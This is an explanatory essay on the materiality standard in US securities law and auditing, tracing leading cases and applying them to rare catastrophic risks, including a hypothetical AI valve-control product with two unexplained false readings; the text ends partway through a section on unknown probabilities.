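# Qualitative materiality and rare, severe events: from securities law and auditing to AI failures

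## What materiality decides, and why rare disasters are hard for it

In US securities law and auditing, a fact about a company is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. Company lawyers use this test to decide what to tell shareholders, auditors use it to decide which errors in the accounts need correcting, and judges use it when investors sue for fraud. They have mostly applied it to ordinary business facts, such as merger talks or overstated earnings. The test also applies to AI developers that sell shares to the public, and some of the most feared AI failures have happened rarely or never. It is not obvious how the test should treat an event that is very unlikely but would be very harmful, when there is little evidence about it.

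Materiality filters what companies must disclose. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates the securities markets, attaches the word "material" to many of its disclosure requirements. Under the SEC's *Definitions* (2024) in the Code of Federal Regulations, the word "limits the information required" to matters that a reasonable investor would probably weigh in deciding whether to buy or sell. A company must therefore include material facts when another rule requires it to cover a subject, but materiality alone does not create a duty to disclose.

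Disclosure needs a materiality filter because readers have limited attention. In *Matrixx Initiatives, Inc. v. Siracusano* (2011), a case about a cold remedy, the Supreme Court repeated its earlier concern that too low a standard would lead managers to bury shareholders in trivial information. When the SEC trimmed its disclosure rules in *FAST Act Modernization and Simplification of Regulation S-K* (2019), it promised to cut companies' costs while still giving investors all material information, which left only immaterial information open to cutting.

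### A company speaking to investors

After the stock market crash of 1929, Congress passed two statutes to regulate securities. The Securities Act of 1933 covers the sale of new securities. A company that wants to sell shares to the public files a registration statement with the SEC. The main part of this statement is the prospectus, which tells potential buyers about the business, its finances and the terms of the offer. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 covers later trading in the shares and the annual and quarterly reports that the company must keep filing.

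Prospectuses and periodic reports contain risk factors, passages that describe what could go wrong and how it would hurt the company's business. A risk factor gives less protection than it seems to if the event it warns of has already happened. In the *Matrixx* litigation, shareholders complained that the company had warned of possible lawsuits without mentioning that customers had already sued, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Duty to Disclose to Shareholders* (2011).

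Many investor fraud suits rest on Rule 10b-5, which the SEC issued under Section 10(b) of the 1934 Act. The rule appears in the Code of Federal Regulations as *Employment of manipulative and deceptive devices*. Its central clause, 10b-5(b), makes it unlawful to state a material fact untruly, or to leave out a material fact that people need if the speaker's other statements are not to mislead them. Section 10(b) has no express provision for private lawsuits, but the courts have read a right to sue into it. An investor who uses that right must prove six things, which the Supreme Court listed in *Matrixx*:

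1. The defendant misrepresented or omitted a material fact.
2. The defendant acted with scienter, "a mental state embracing intent to deceive, manipulate, or defraud". An honest mistake is not enough. Whether recklessness is enough the Court has left open.
3. The misrepresentation or omission had a connection with the purchase or sale of a security.
4. The investor relied on it. Few shareholders read filings, so in class actions courts often presume that people who bought at the market price relied on whatever false information the price had absorbed. Lawyers call this theory fraud on the market.
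5. The investor lost money.
6. The misrepresentation caused the loss. Having paid too much does not settle this. In *Dura Pharmaceuticals v. Broudo* (2005) the Supreme Court held that an inflated purchase price does not by itself amount to the loss an investor must prove.

A note on Open Casebook, a site for law school casebooks, treats the elements as the same as those of common-law fraud, the older judge-made action for deceit. Materiality is only part of the first element. A company can keep quiet about a material danger and still win in court because nobody there meant to deceive or because the share price never fell, so later readers can't infer from the win how important the danger was. The loss requirement is especially hard to meet for a disaster that has not happened, because until some news of the danger gets out, the price has not dropped on account of it and investors have little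 to sue over. Courts therefore tend to see these facts after the news is out, and sometimes after the harm has occurred.

### An auditor judging errors in accounts

Auditors apply materiality more narrowly, to misstatements in a company's financial statements. Misstatements are amounts or disclosures that depart from the accounting rules, including required ones that are missing. The company's managers prepare the statements, and an independent accountant then examines them and gives an audit opinion, a formal conclusion on whether they present the company's finances fairly, in all material respects, under those rules. The opinion offers reasonable assurance rather than a guarantee, and it doesn't cover the safety of what the company sells.

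The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for auditors of companies with publicly traded shares. It issued its materiality standard, *Consideration of Materiality in Planning and Performing an Audit* (2010), as Auditing Standard No. 11 and now lists it as AS 2105. The accounting firm Weaver, in *What Makes an Audit Issue "Material"?*, points out that the standard does not define materiality and instead uses the Supreme Court's wording. This makes little difference, because the SEC's staff, in *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999), had already called the accountants' own formula "in substance identical" to the courts'.

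An auditor uses materiality at two points. When planning the audit, the auditor must set it as a specific amount, such as $10 million for a company that earns $200 million a year. The auditor then sets lower limits for individual accounts, so that several small undetected errors do not add up to a large one. Some items need a still lower figure because their circumstances are sensitive, such as the PCAOB's example of conflicts of interest in a company's dealings with related parties. At the end of the audit, the auditor weighs both the size and the circumstances of any errors the company has not corrected, because the SEC's staff insists that size is only the start of the analysis.

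Auditors plan their search for misstatements around amounts, although their final judgment of materiality also considers a misstatement's nature. The PCAOB accepts that "it ordinarily is not practical to design audit procedures" to catch misstatements that matter only because of their nature, though auditors must stay alert for them.

If an error in published accounts is material, the company must restate them, which accountants call a "Big R" restatement. A company must also correct an old error that was immaterial at the time if either correcting it or leaving it alone would be material to this year's accounts, according to a statement by the SEC's acting chief accountant reported on the law-firm blog Cooley PubCo (2022).

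Managers and auditors also classify faults in the controls that are supposed to catch errors. The most severe is a material weakness, which the Code of Federal Regulations defines as a fault that leaves a reasonable possibility of a material misstatement going unprevented or undetected. A significant deficiency is less severe but still deserves the attention of the people who oversee the company's reporting. A material weakness can exist even if no error has occurred, so a possibility alone can be serious enough to report, but it must be a possibility that the accounts will be wrong.

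### Two failures in six thousand

Suppose a company earns $200 million a year, most of it from AI software that operates pressure valves at chemical plants. The software has carried out 6,000 emergency shutdowns. Twice it reported a relief valve as open when the valve was shut. Both times an operator noticed and opened the valve by hand, and the company spent about $40,000 on site visits. If nobody had noticed, a tank could have burst, killed hundreds of people and left the company facing claims worth more than everything it owns. The engineers have been unable to reproduce the fault and are not sure whether the software or a sensor caused it.

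Sensible investors could disagree about whether this is material. It has cost 0.02% of a year's profit so far, which is negligible, but the bad case would destroy the company. The fault has appeared once in 3,000 shutdowns, and a disaster should be rarer, since an operator also has to miss the fault. But if customers run 6,000 shutdowns a year, they can expect the fault about twice a year, and each time the last safeguard is an operator noticing it. The evidence is two log entries with no known cause. One investor could put them down to a bad sensor, and another could think they are the most important thing to know about the company.

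Ordinary accounting errors are easier to judge because, once found, they usually have an amount that the auditor can compare with profit. The valve fault's possible outcomes range from nothing to ruin, and the odds of the worst ones are unknown. Choosing a single figure to represent that range, whether the cost to date or the worst case, largely decides whether the fault is material.

The auditor may also never see the fault, because it is a defect in a product and the accounts may be completely accurate. An auditor who planned the work around a threshold of $10 million would have little reason to look at $40,000 of site visits. The danger appears in the accounts only if the accounting rules on possible losses require the company to set money aside or add a note.

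The test itself creates two further difficulties. Under Rule 10b-5, courts must judge a statement by the circumstances in which the speaker made it, but once a tank has burst, it is hard for a judge to assess honestly how those two log entries looked beforehand. The second difficulty is whose harm counts. The reasonable investor is deciding about an investment, so on the usual financial reading the deaths count through lawsuits, lost customers and the reaction of regulators. If the law capped the company's liability at a low figure, the same explosion might matter much less under the test, even though it would be just as terrible for the people living nearby.

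### Materiality, duty and proof

People arguing about a fault like this often confuse three questions that can have different answers: whether the fact is material, whether the company has a duty to disclose it, and whether anyone has proved it.

Rule 10b-5 does not impose a duty on companies to disclose every material fact. In *Matrixx*, the Supreme Court remarked that companies can control what they have to disclose under the rule by controlling what they say to the market. *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024) illustrates this. In 2016 the UN's shipping body capped the sulfur content of ship fuel at 0.5% from 2020. A Macquarie subsidiary stored a fuel oil that typically contains close to 3% sulfur, but Macquarie did not discuss the cap in its public offering documents. In February 2018 Macquarie announced that customers had contracted for less storage, partly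 because the market for that oil was declining, and its share price fell by about 41%. Shareholders sued, citing a separate SEC rule that requires companies to describe known trends likely to have a material effect on their results.

The Court held unanimously that breaking the separate rule does not by itself give investors a claim under Rule 10b-5(b). They need a half-truth, a statement that misleads because of what the speaker left out. Silence that makes no particular statement misleading is a pure omission, which Rule 10b-5(b) does not cover. The valve company is therefore safer under Rule 10b-5(b) if it says nothing about reliability than if it advertises a spotless record.

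Section 11 of the 1933 Act makes a company liable for omitting a material fact that the rules require in a registration statement, even if the omission doesn't make anything else misleading. Omitting the same two log entries could therefore be unlawful in a registration statement but lawful in a press release, even though they are equally important to an investor in both cases. Disclosure duties can also be removed when investors' interest in the information hasn't changed. In September 2026, the SEC proposed dropping its rule that companies must publish shareholders' proposals, according to the Pulitzer Center's *U.S. Regulator Proposes Another Blow to Corporate Transparency*.

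People confuse materiality with proof more often than with any other question. A fault can be material before the company has established its cause, because investors act on suspicions, as engineers and doctors do. In *Matrixx*, the Supreme Court refused to make statistical significance a condition of materiality. The strength of the evidence still counts, and two log entries should move an investor less than two hundred would, but the evidence doesn't have to reach a fixed level before a fact can be material. A proven fact can also be immaterial. No investor would care about a harmless fault in a product that brings in a thousandth of the company's sales, even if engineers had documented every detail of it.

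The plaintiffs' allegations in the leading cases had not been proved in court, which limits what we can conclude from them. Both *Matrixx* and *Macquarie* reached the Supreme Court on a motion to dismiss, the stage at which judges assume that the plaintiff's allegations are true and ask only whether they would amount to a legal claim. In *Matrixx*, the Court ruled that the shareholders had alleged enough, but it did not find that the cold remedy had caused anyone to lose their sense of smell. In *Macquarie*, it did not decide whether the sulfur cap was material.

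## The reasonable investor and the total mix of information

The modern definition of materiality comes from a dispute over a 1969 takeover. National Industries bought 34% of TSC Industries' shares from TSC's founder and his family, and put five nominees on TSC's board of ten. That October the board approved a plan to sell all of TSC's assets to National, with National's nominees abstaining. In return, TSC's shareholders would get National preferred stock and warrants, which are rights to buy shares later at a fixed price. The two companies sent the shareholders a proxy statement, the document a company must provide when it asks for their votes, and the shareholders approved the deal.

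A TSC shareholder called Northway sued under an SEC rule against misleading proxy statements. The dispute in the U.S. Supreme Court's *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976) concerned four facts that the companies had left out:

1. National's president chaired TSC's board, and its executive vice president chaired TSC's executive committee.
2. Both companies had said in SEC filings that National "may be deemed" to be TSC's parent, meaning that it controlled TSC.
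3. The investment bank that had declared the terms fair had valued the warrants at about $3.50 each, while their market price was $5.25. At the lower value, by the appeals court's arithmetic, owners of TSC common stock would gain only 2% over the market price of their shares instead of 22%.
4. Purchases by National and a mutual fund with ties to it made up 8.5% of reported trading in National's stock, which suggested that they might be propping up its price.

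The appeals court ruled for Northway on these omissions without a trial. It defined material facts as "all facts which a reasonable shareholder might consider important".

The Supreme Court reversed without dissent. Lower courts' tests had ranged from the "might" version to a stricter one that required a likely effect on the shareholder's vote. Justice Thurgood Marshall chose a threshold between the two. Northway had to show "a substantial likelihood" that a reasonable shareholder would have found the missing fact important when voting, but not that anyone would have voted differently.

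Marshall objected to "might" on practical grounds. Damages under the proxy rule can be very large, so managers who feared a lawsuit over every omission could protect themselves by disclosing everything, which would "bury the shareholders in an avalanche of trivial information". But Marshall also wrote that courts should resolve doubts about a fact's importance in favor of shareholders, partly because managers control the contents of the proxy statement.

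Marshall agreed with an earlier judge, Henry Friendly, that "might" was "too suggestive of mere possibility, however unlikely". Rare disasters can still meet the test, because it concerns the likelihood that a shareholder would care, which is separate from the likelihood of the event. For example, an investor can be almost certain to care about a 1% chance of losing everything and to ignore a $500 repair bill that is sure to arrive.

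### Long lists of remote dangers

The avalanche argument applies most obviously to risk factors. The company with the valve software could list earthquakes, sabotage, solar storms and hundreds of other causes of an explosion, but readers would learn little more than that chemical plants are dangerous. A long list also makes it easy to hide the one danger the company has particular reason to worry about. The argument therefore supports leaving out remote dangers that every similar business faces, but it is a poor reason to leave out two false readings by the company's own product, which could be described in two sentences.

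The SEC is now using the same argument to shorten company filings. In *Statement by Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K*, Atkins (2026) cited Marshall's avalanche when ordering a review of Regulation S-K, the SEC's main set of disclosure requirements outside the financial statements. He wants the requirements to focus on material information and stop compelling companies to disclose the rest. This effort led to a November proposal, the SEC's *Executive Compensation Disclosure Reform* (2026), which covers executives' pay but doesn't address risk factors.

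*TSC* gives this program less support than the citation suggests. Marshall was deciding when shareholders could sue over an omission. He expressly left the SEC free to require disclosure of stock purchases like National's, even if no one had manipulated the price. By the same reasoning, the SEC could require companies to report every failure of a safety system without first showing that each one was material.

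### Adding one fact to the mix

In Marshall's other wording of the test, a fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably see it as having "significantly altered the 'total mix'" of available information. To apply this, a judge or juror works out what investors already knew, adds the missing fact and any explanation it needs, and considers how much difference they make.

The proxy statement in *TSC* omitted four facts, including who chaired the board. But it did disclose that National owned 34% of TSC, that nobody else owned more than 10%, that half the directors were National's nominees, and what jobs those nominees held at National. Given these disclosures, shareholders would have learned only a little more about National's influence from knowing who chaired the board.

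The "parent" filings were weaker still, because nobody had established that National really controlled TSC. The companies would have had to add a disclaimer saying so, and shareholders would have learned very little from the filing and the disclaimer together. Marshall was comparing the filings with what shareholders had already learned from the proxy statement. He did not argue that they could have looked up the filings for themselves.

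On the warrants, the companies pointed out that TSC's shares had risen since they set the terms in early October, perhaps because news of the deal had got out. At the October prices, common shareholders stood to gain 14% even with the warrants valued at $3.50. The Court left a jury to decide whether the proxy statement had led shareholders to expect 22%, and whether the gap between 14% and 22% was material.

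The ruling on the stock purchases is the most relevant part of the case for dangers with little evidence behind them. The appeals court had wanted the purchases disclosed so that shareholders could decide for themselves whether they amounted to manipulation. The Supreme Court refused to impose liability for failing to disclose a suspicion that the company might know to be false. If National and the fund had bought independently and for ordinary reasons, the purchases did not affect whether shareholders could trust the market price, so Northway would have to show that manipulation had taken place.

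Two of the opinion's footnotes make it hard for a company to use this ruling to justify keeping quiet about any unproven danger. In one, Marshall noted that there was no sign that National had been unsure whether manipulation had occurred. In the other, he wrote that omitting the 34% stake and the five board seats would have been material even if National's control of TSC was uncertain, because the Court would not resolve the managers' own doubt "against disclosure of facts so obviously suggestive of control". The valve company's engineers are unsure whether their software caused the false readings, so National's defense would not fit the company well.

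Suppose the valve company's prospectus warns that its software "may malfunction". Investors already know this about all software. The two log entries would add a rough failure rate, the direction of the error (a shut valve reported as open) and the fact that a human operator was the last safeguard. In fairness, the company would add that operators caught both errors and that a sensor may have been to blame. Even with that explanation, investors would learn much more about this company than they could from the general warning. A judge would probably let a jury decide whether the difference was significant. A judge can decide that question for the plaintiff without a jury only if the omitted fact is so obviously important that reasonable people could not disagree, and for that reason the ruling in *TSC* did not declare any of the four omissions immaterial.

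### Whose judgment counts

In *Basic Inc. v. Levinson* (1988), the Supreme Court extended the *TSC* test to fraud suits under Rule 10b-5. Basic had publicly denied three times that it was negotiating a merger before agreeing to one. It argued that merger talks are immaterial until the two sides agree on a price and a structure, in part because investors might give too much weight to talks that could still collapse. The Court replied, quoting another court, that this argument "assumes that investors are nitwits". Reasonable investors can understand that something may not happen, so a company can't call a remote danger immaterial on the ground that shareholders would panic if they heard about it.

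The courts have been much less clear about what else the reasonable investor knows or owns. The reasonable investor could be a retired teacher with half their life savings in one company, or a pension fund with engineers on call and shares in 2,000 companies. The engineers could estimate how often an operator would miss a false reading, while the teacher would probably rely on the company's general assurances about safety. If the valve company failed, the teacher could be ruined, but the fund would lose only a small share of its assets.

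Critics have long complained that nobody can predict what the reasonable investor would find important, and defenders answer that any precise rule would miss facts that matter. Amanda Rose, in *The Reasonable Investor of Federal Securities Law*, compares this standard with the "reasonable person" standard that juries use to judge carelessness in accident cases, and finds the uncertainty about the reasonable investor "both greater and more pernicious". This is a problem for *TSC*, which relied on the same analogy when it left materiality to juries, because jurors know from experience how a careful driver behaves but few have ever valued a company.

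In *Reasonable Investor(s)*, Lin (2015) calls the assumption that there is only one type of reasonable investor "elegantly false" and wants regulators to protect many types. This describes the market more accurately, but if a fact is material whenever it matters to any one type of investor, far more facts become material and disclosure documents get longer, a problem Marshall would have recognized.

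Courts may be moving toward a more flexible standard of the reasonable investor. *Who is the "reasonable investor"?* examines *Flannery v. SEC* and *United States v. Litvak* and suggests that judges may give more weight to how sophisticated the actual buyers were and what kind of market they were trading in. This would help a company that sold shares privately to technology funds and could argue that its buyers already understood the dangers of AI. The argument would be weaker for a fault that only the company's own engineers had seen. Madden, in *Significance and the Materiality Tautology*, describes the whole subject as "a terrible fog". The tautology in the title is a real weakness, because a test that calls a fact important if a reasonable person would find it important leaves most of the judgment to whoever applies it.

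### The share price as a test

One way to make the standard less vague is to look at how actual investors reacted. The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Delaware, New Jersey and Pennsylvania, has taken this approach furthest. It reasons that in an efficient market, where prices quickly absorb public information, news that matters to investors will move the price. If the price doesn't move when the company discloses a fact, the court treats that fact as immaterial.

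In *Oran v. Stafford* (2000), the Third Circuit applied this rule to a safety problem. American Home Products sold two weight-loss drugs, Pondimin and Redux. By November 1995 it knew that at least 31 European users of diet pills had heart-valve abnormalities, and had told the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about eight of them. In March 1997 doctors at the Mayo Clinic and another health system told the company about 17 more cases in the United States. The public first heard of the American cases on July 8, when there were 24. The company, the clinic and the FDA all stressed that nobody had proved the drugs were the cause, and the share price did not fall.

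On September 12 the FDA told the company about a survey in which 92 of 291 users had heart-valve abnormalities. The company withdrew both drugs on the next business day, and its shares fell by about 5%. Two days later newspapers reported that the company had known of possible problems since at least March and faced heavy liability, and the shares fell by nearly 6% more. Shareholders sued. The trial judge held that the July data were immaterial as a matter of law because their release had not moved the share price, and that disclosing the European cases would not have changed the July announcement much. The appeals court upheld the dismissal.

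This result has some merit. Investors in July had 24 reports and no established cause, while investors in September had a survey in which almost a third of users were affected, so it was reasonable for them to react differently. The price test also guards against hindsight, because it relies on a judgment that people with money at stake made before they knew how things would turn out. But the July price reflected only investors' reaction to a hedged announcement. They did not yet know about the European cases, or that the company had known about the American ones for months without disclosing them, and the fall in price after the newspaper stories suggests that this information mattered to some investors.

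The Third Circuit's *In Re Merck & Co. Securities Litigation* (2005) went further. Merck was preparing to sell shares in a subsidiary, Medco, that counted patients' co-payments as its own revenue. Merck disclosed some details of this practice in a filing. According to a case brief by Quimbee, Merck's shares rose from $55.02 to $55.05 after the filing, then fell from $52.20 to $49.98 in June, when the *Wall Street Journal* published an estimate of the amounts. According to Lexplug's brief, the court looked at the immediate reaction to the filing and held the disclosure immaterial. This approach presumes that investors understood the filing, even though a journalist had to infer the amounts from it.

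That presumption is stronger than the theory behind it justifies. Open Casebook's *Securities Trading* explains why markets cannot be perfectly efficient. If prices always matched the best estimate of value, nobody could profit from research, so nobody would do the research that keeps prices accurate. *Bright-Line Rules and Inefficient Markets* (Boyle, 2012) calls the Third Circuit's doctrine "ripe for revision". The rule is also hard to reconcile with *Basic*, in which the Supreme Court warned that a test treating any single fact as always decisive would classify too much or too little as material.

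Courts still use the rule. A&O Shearman's *Court Dismisses Putative Class Action Against Biotechnology Co* describes a case in which the shares fell after the alleged correction but recovered within two trading days, and the judge took the recovery as a sign that the information was immaterial. The appeals court has since paid more attention to how investors get information. In *San Diego County Employees Retirement Association v. Johnson & Johnson* (2025), a ruling that does not bind later courts, the Third Circuit accepted that already public information could still move the price when someone presented it more clearly or credibly, according to the legal research site Casemine.

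Share prices can be useful evidence of materiality, but they don't define it. Ferrell and Roper explain in *Price Impact, Materiality, and Halliburton II* that the Supreme Court's 2014 *Halliburton* decision let companies defend themselves by showing that a misstatement had not affected the share price. That defense concerns reliance, which investors must establish separately from materiality.

### A disaster that has not happened

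The price test works badly for a disaster that has not happened. It measures how the share price reacts to a disclosure, so a company still deciding whether to disclose a danger can only guess at the result. Even after disclosure, a small chance of ruin is hard to see in the price. Suppose a share costs $50 and investors learn of a 1-in-1,000 chance that it will become worthless. If they subtract only the expected loss, the price falls by 5 cents. Nobody could detect that fall in a share that typically moves by 1%, or 50 cents, a day. By the usual statistical standard, an expert could attribute a one-day drop to the news only if it were about $1, which corresponds to a 1-in-50 chance of total loss.

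The reasonable-investor test can at least be applied in advance, but the result depends on what the investor owns. Suppose an investor has $1 million spread equally over 500 companies, including the valve company. If one plant explodes and the valve company goes bankrupt, the investor loses $2,000, or 0.2% of the total. Because the investor is diversified, the disaster barely harms the person whose judgment decides whether it is material.

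Now suppose that the same fault exists in software that runs power grids, and that a failure would wipe out the software company and cut the value of every other company by 30%. The investor would lose about $301,000, and spreading the money over more companies would not help. Selling the software company's shares beforehand would save only $2,000. If materiality depends on the decision to buy or sell that one stock, it leaves out nearly all of the investor's loss. A professional might still demand a lower price for the stock, since losses hurt more when everything else is falling too, but no one can lose more on a share than it is worth.

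The original wording of *TSC* leads to a different answer because that case concerned a shareholder vote. Shareholders who elect directors can help decide whether the software company fixes the fault, and a diversified shareholder has about $301,000 at stake in that decision. That shareholder would have good reason to consider the fault important when voting, even if it mattered little to the decision to hold the shares. Neither *TSC* nor *Basic* involved a danger to the rest of a shareholder's portfolio, so it is unclear whether a court would count losses there.

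## Weighing probability against magnitude

When an event may never happen, courts weigh how likely it is against how large its effect would be. Lawyers call this the probability-magnitude test. It comes from a case about good news, the discovery of copper and zinc ore in Canada.

### One drill hole in Ontario

In November 1963, after six years of looking for minerals in eastern Canada, Texas Gulf Sulphur drilled a hole just over an inch wide near Timmins, Ontario. The company's chief geologist estimated by eye that nearly 600 feet of the rock core averaged 1.15% copper and 8.64% zinc. The company wanted to buy the neighboring land before anyone found out, so it hid the hole, deliberately drilled a barren one nearby and then stopped drilling until the end of March.

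During those months, several officers and employees bought shares, as did people they had tipped off. The group's holdings grew from 1,135 shares to 8,235 shares and 12,300 calls, which are short-term rights to buy shares at a fixed price. In April 1964 the company announced that it had found at least 25 million tons of ore. Its share price rose from about $17 at the close on the day drilling began to about $58 by mid-May.

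The SEC sued under Rule 10b-5, under which insiders who know a material fact must disclose it or refrain from trading, so much of the case depended on whether a single core was material. The trial judge thought the core too "remote" to have had much effect on the share price, and held that nothing was material until April 9, when the company had results from more holes. The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, disagreed. Judge Waterman (1968), in *SEC v. Texas Gulf Sulphur Co*, wrote that materiality depends on balancing "the indicated probability that the event will occur" against its "anticipated magnitude", in light of everything else the company does. He reasoned that the chance of a mine "surely was more than marginal" and that the mine would be vast, so a reasonable investor, even a speculative one, would have wanted to know about the core.

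Waterman did not put a number on either the probability or the magnitude. He relied heavily on how people had traded after learning about the core. Some of them had never bought calls before, or even the company's shares, and he called their trading "the only truly objective evidence" of how important the core was. Such evidence is persuasive for an ore strike, but it would seldom help with a rare disaster. An engineer who learns of a 1-in-200 danger has little reason to bet against the company, because the bet will lose 199 times out of 200. A court could therefore infer very little from the fact that nobody sold shares.

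Two of the nine judges dissented. Judge Moore pointed out that experts on both sides had refused to estimate how much ore lay beyond the core, and that the defense's experts thought nobody could estimate the odds of finding a mine. One of those experts had drilled 52 more holes after a very attractive first one and found no more ore. Texas Gulf had drilled 65 equally promising sites without finding anything worth mining.

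The 65 failures are weaker evidence than they look, because those sites were as promising as Timmins before drilling, but Timmins had since produced a core. The company's own geophysicist and four of its expert witnesses had never seen or heard of a comparable first hole in that kind of deposit. The story of the 52 holes is a better objection because it starts with a good core, but it is a single example.

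### Why the Supreme Court refused a cutoff

The Supreme Court considered the test twenty years later in *Basic*, the case about the three denials of merger talks. Basic made heat-resistant materials for the steel industry, and from September 1976 its directors and officers met and spoke by telephone with a larger company, Combustion Engineering. In December 1978 Basic's board accepted Combustion's offer of $46 a share. The shareholders who sued had sold after the first denial, at prices from about $20 to just over $30.

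Basic wanted merger talks to count as material only once the companies had reached an "agreement in principle" on price and structure, a cutoff that came from the Third Circuit. In the transcript of the oral argument, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Basic Incorporated, et al. v. Max L. Levinson, et al* (1987), a justice imagined Basic falsely claiming that its managers had never met anyone from Combustion. Basic's lawyer agreed that even this would be immaterial if the companies had not yet reached an agreement. The shareholders' lawyer added that companies usually settle price and structure on the day they announce a merger, or late the night before. Under Basic's cutoff, a company could therefore have lied about a merger until a few hours before announcing it.

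In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Basic, Inc. v. Levinson* (1988), Justice Harry Blackmun rejected three arguments for treating merger talks as immaterial until the companies agree on price and structure. The first was that earlier disclosure could mislead investors. He rejected it because it assumed investors were "nitwits" who couldn't understand that a merger might fall through. The second was that companies wanted secrecy because a rival bidder might spoil the deal. Blackmun thought this might bear on when a company has a duty to speak, but not on how much investors would care about the talks. The third was that a clear line would be easier for managers to follow. He agreed that it would, but said nobody had explained why investors' interest should begin at that line.

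The Court also rejected the appeals court's reasoning that once Basic denied the talks, they became material because they made the denial untrue. Blackmun replied that falsely denying an insignificant fact does not make it significant.

That left the Texas Gulf balance, which Blackmun applied to mergers by quoting Judge Friendly. Friendly had written in an earlier case that a takeover is the most important event in a small company's life, "to wit, its death". He concluded that talks about such a merger can become material sooner than talks about a lesser deal, even though most early talks fail. This reasoning also matters for disasters, because an event with a large enough effect can be material at a lower probability.

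The U.S. Supreme Court said that to assess the probability of a merger, judges and juries should look for signs of interest among both companies' leaders, such as board resolutions, instructions to investment bankers and negotiations between the principals. To assess its magnitude, they should consider the size of the two companies and how far the offer might exceed the market price. None of these facts is required, and none short of completing the deal is enough by itself. In a footnote, the Court agreed with the SEC that a possible merger can matter to investors even if it never happens. Likewise, a danger can be material at the time even if no harm follows.

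This kind of evidence applies less well to accidents. Executives decide whether to merge, so their minutes and instructions are good evidence of whether a merger will happen, but they do not decide whether a valve will fail. The nearest equivalents are test results, near misses and managers' reactions to them, such as halting shipments or asking for more insurance. But a careless company would react less than a careful one, so its records could make the same fault look less serious.

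The precedents also cover a narrower range of odds than lawyers sometimes assume. In *Basic*, the Court limited its ruling to merger talks and expressly declined to address other uncertain information, such as earnings forecasts. It cited with approval an earlier case in which a merger was "still less than probable", which could mean a 40% chance, but the talks were material because the deal promised a very large rise in earnings. No court described the odds in *Texas Gulf* or *Basic* as 1 in 200. Friendly's reasoning extends naturally to such odds, but applying it to them goes beyond what these cases decided.

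### A likely small loss and an unlikely ruin

Suppose a company worth $10 billion faces two dangers, a lawsuit it may well lose and a disaster that would destroy it. The expected loss from each is the size of the loss multiplied by its probability.

| | Lawsuit | Disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 30% | 1 in 200 |
| Loss to shareholders | $200 million | $10 billion |
| Expected loss to shareholders | $60 million | $50 million |
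| Harm to other people | None | $500 billion |
| Expected harm to other people | None | $2.5 billion |

The lawsuit and the disaster represent almost the same expected loss to shareholders, 0.6% and 0.5% of the company's value. A company that discloses the lawsuit would have trouble explaining why it left out the disaster. The disaster's 1-in-200 probability is not enough to justify the omission, because the balancing test also counts the size of the loss. Accounting rules are more lenient and generally let a company leave out a loss that it judges remote, however large.

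The missing fact may be worth less to investors than the whole expected loss, because they already assume that some things will go wrong. A case about the 2010 Deepwater Horizon explosion illustrates the difference. After the explosion, many investors no longer believed BP's claim that it had reformed its safety practices.

Shareholders who had bought before the explosion alleged that BP had exaggerated its safety improvements, and they sought up to $18.53 a share, based on the fall in price afterwards. *In re BP p.l.c. Securities Litigation*, a 2014 decision of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas, quotes a response from BP's expert witness. In the expert's example, a company must draw one marble from an urn of 100 and pay $1 million if it is red. The company tells investors that one marble is red when two are. The lie hides $10,000 of expected loss. If the company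 then draws a red marble, its value falls by $990,000, but drawing a red marble would have reduced its value even if it had told the truth.

The court refused to let these shareholders sue as a class using their measure of loss. The ruling was about damages, but the same arithmetic applies to materiality. If investors in the $10 billion company already assume a 1-in-400 chance of ruin and its engineers know it is 1 in 200, the missing fact is worth $25 million, or 0.25% of the company's value.

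Expected loss also leaves out risk aversion, the tendency to mind one large loss more than many small ones that add up to the same amount. Suppose an investor has $1 million, half of it in this company. The lawsuit then has an expected cost of $3,000, and the disaster $2,500. If every halving of the investor's wealth hurts equally, a common assumption in economics, the investor would pay about $3,010 to be rid of the lawsuit and $3,460 to be rid of the disaster. The disaster therefore matters more to this investor, despite its lower expected cost.

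Some investors won't accept risk above a fixed limit. In the BP appeal, *Ludlow v. BP, P.L.C.*, Judge Higginbotham (2015) imagined a company that puts its risk of a major spill at 0.5% when the true figure is 2%. Had it known the true figure, a pension fund whose policy forbids any risk of catastrophe above 1% would not have bought the shares. A bolder fund might still have bought them, but at a lower price. Higginbotham used the example to show that the two funds had suffered different losses, so they could not share one measure of damages. It also shows that a difference of 1.5 percentage points can decide whether an investor buys.

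Risk aversion matters much less for the diversified investor described earlier. With only $2,000 in this company, that investor would pay about $10 to eliminate the risk of the disaster, which is almost exactly the expected loss.

### The limited-liability cap

The largest number in the table, the $500 billion of harm, does not affect the shareholders' expected loss. Because shareholders have limited liability, they can lose what they invested but do not have to pay the company's remaining debts. If the disaster did $5 trillion of harm, they would still lose $10 billion. If they had to pay for all the harm in the original example, their expected loss would rise from $50 million to $2.55 billion, about a quarter of the company's value.

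The cap also affects what shareholders would want the company to do. A $100 million repair that removed the danger would save the public $2.5 billion in expected harm, but it would save shareholders only $50 million in expected losses.

*Basic* gives some support to leaving out the public's losses. Blackmun wrote of the magnitude of a merger "to the issuer", the company whose shares investors were trading. But mergers do not usually injure bystanders, so he had no reason to consider whether harm to other people could count.

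The cap matters most for the rarest disasters. One reply is that it matters less than it seems, because a disaster that kills a $10 billion company is already as large as any event can be on Friendly's scale, and adding the public's losses would not move it any higher. That reply works when the probability is 1 in 200. At 1 in a million, the shareholders' expected loss is only $10,000, and few people would call that material to a company of this size. The test excludes the public's expected loss of $500,000.

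A second reply is that investor disclosure was never meant to protect bystanders, and that safety regulators and liability law should protect them instead. I find this convincing as an account of the test's purpose.

 
It does mean that nobody should read "immaterial to investors" as "unimportant".

### Odds that nobody knows

A real company would not have an estimate nearly as precise as the example's 1 in 200. The expected loss would be $500 million if the true chance were 1 in 20, and $5 million if it were 1 in 2,000. Moore's dissent in *Texas Gulf* rested on this difficulty. He saw no basis for a court to declare a probability more than marginal if experts cannot estimate it.

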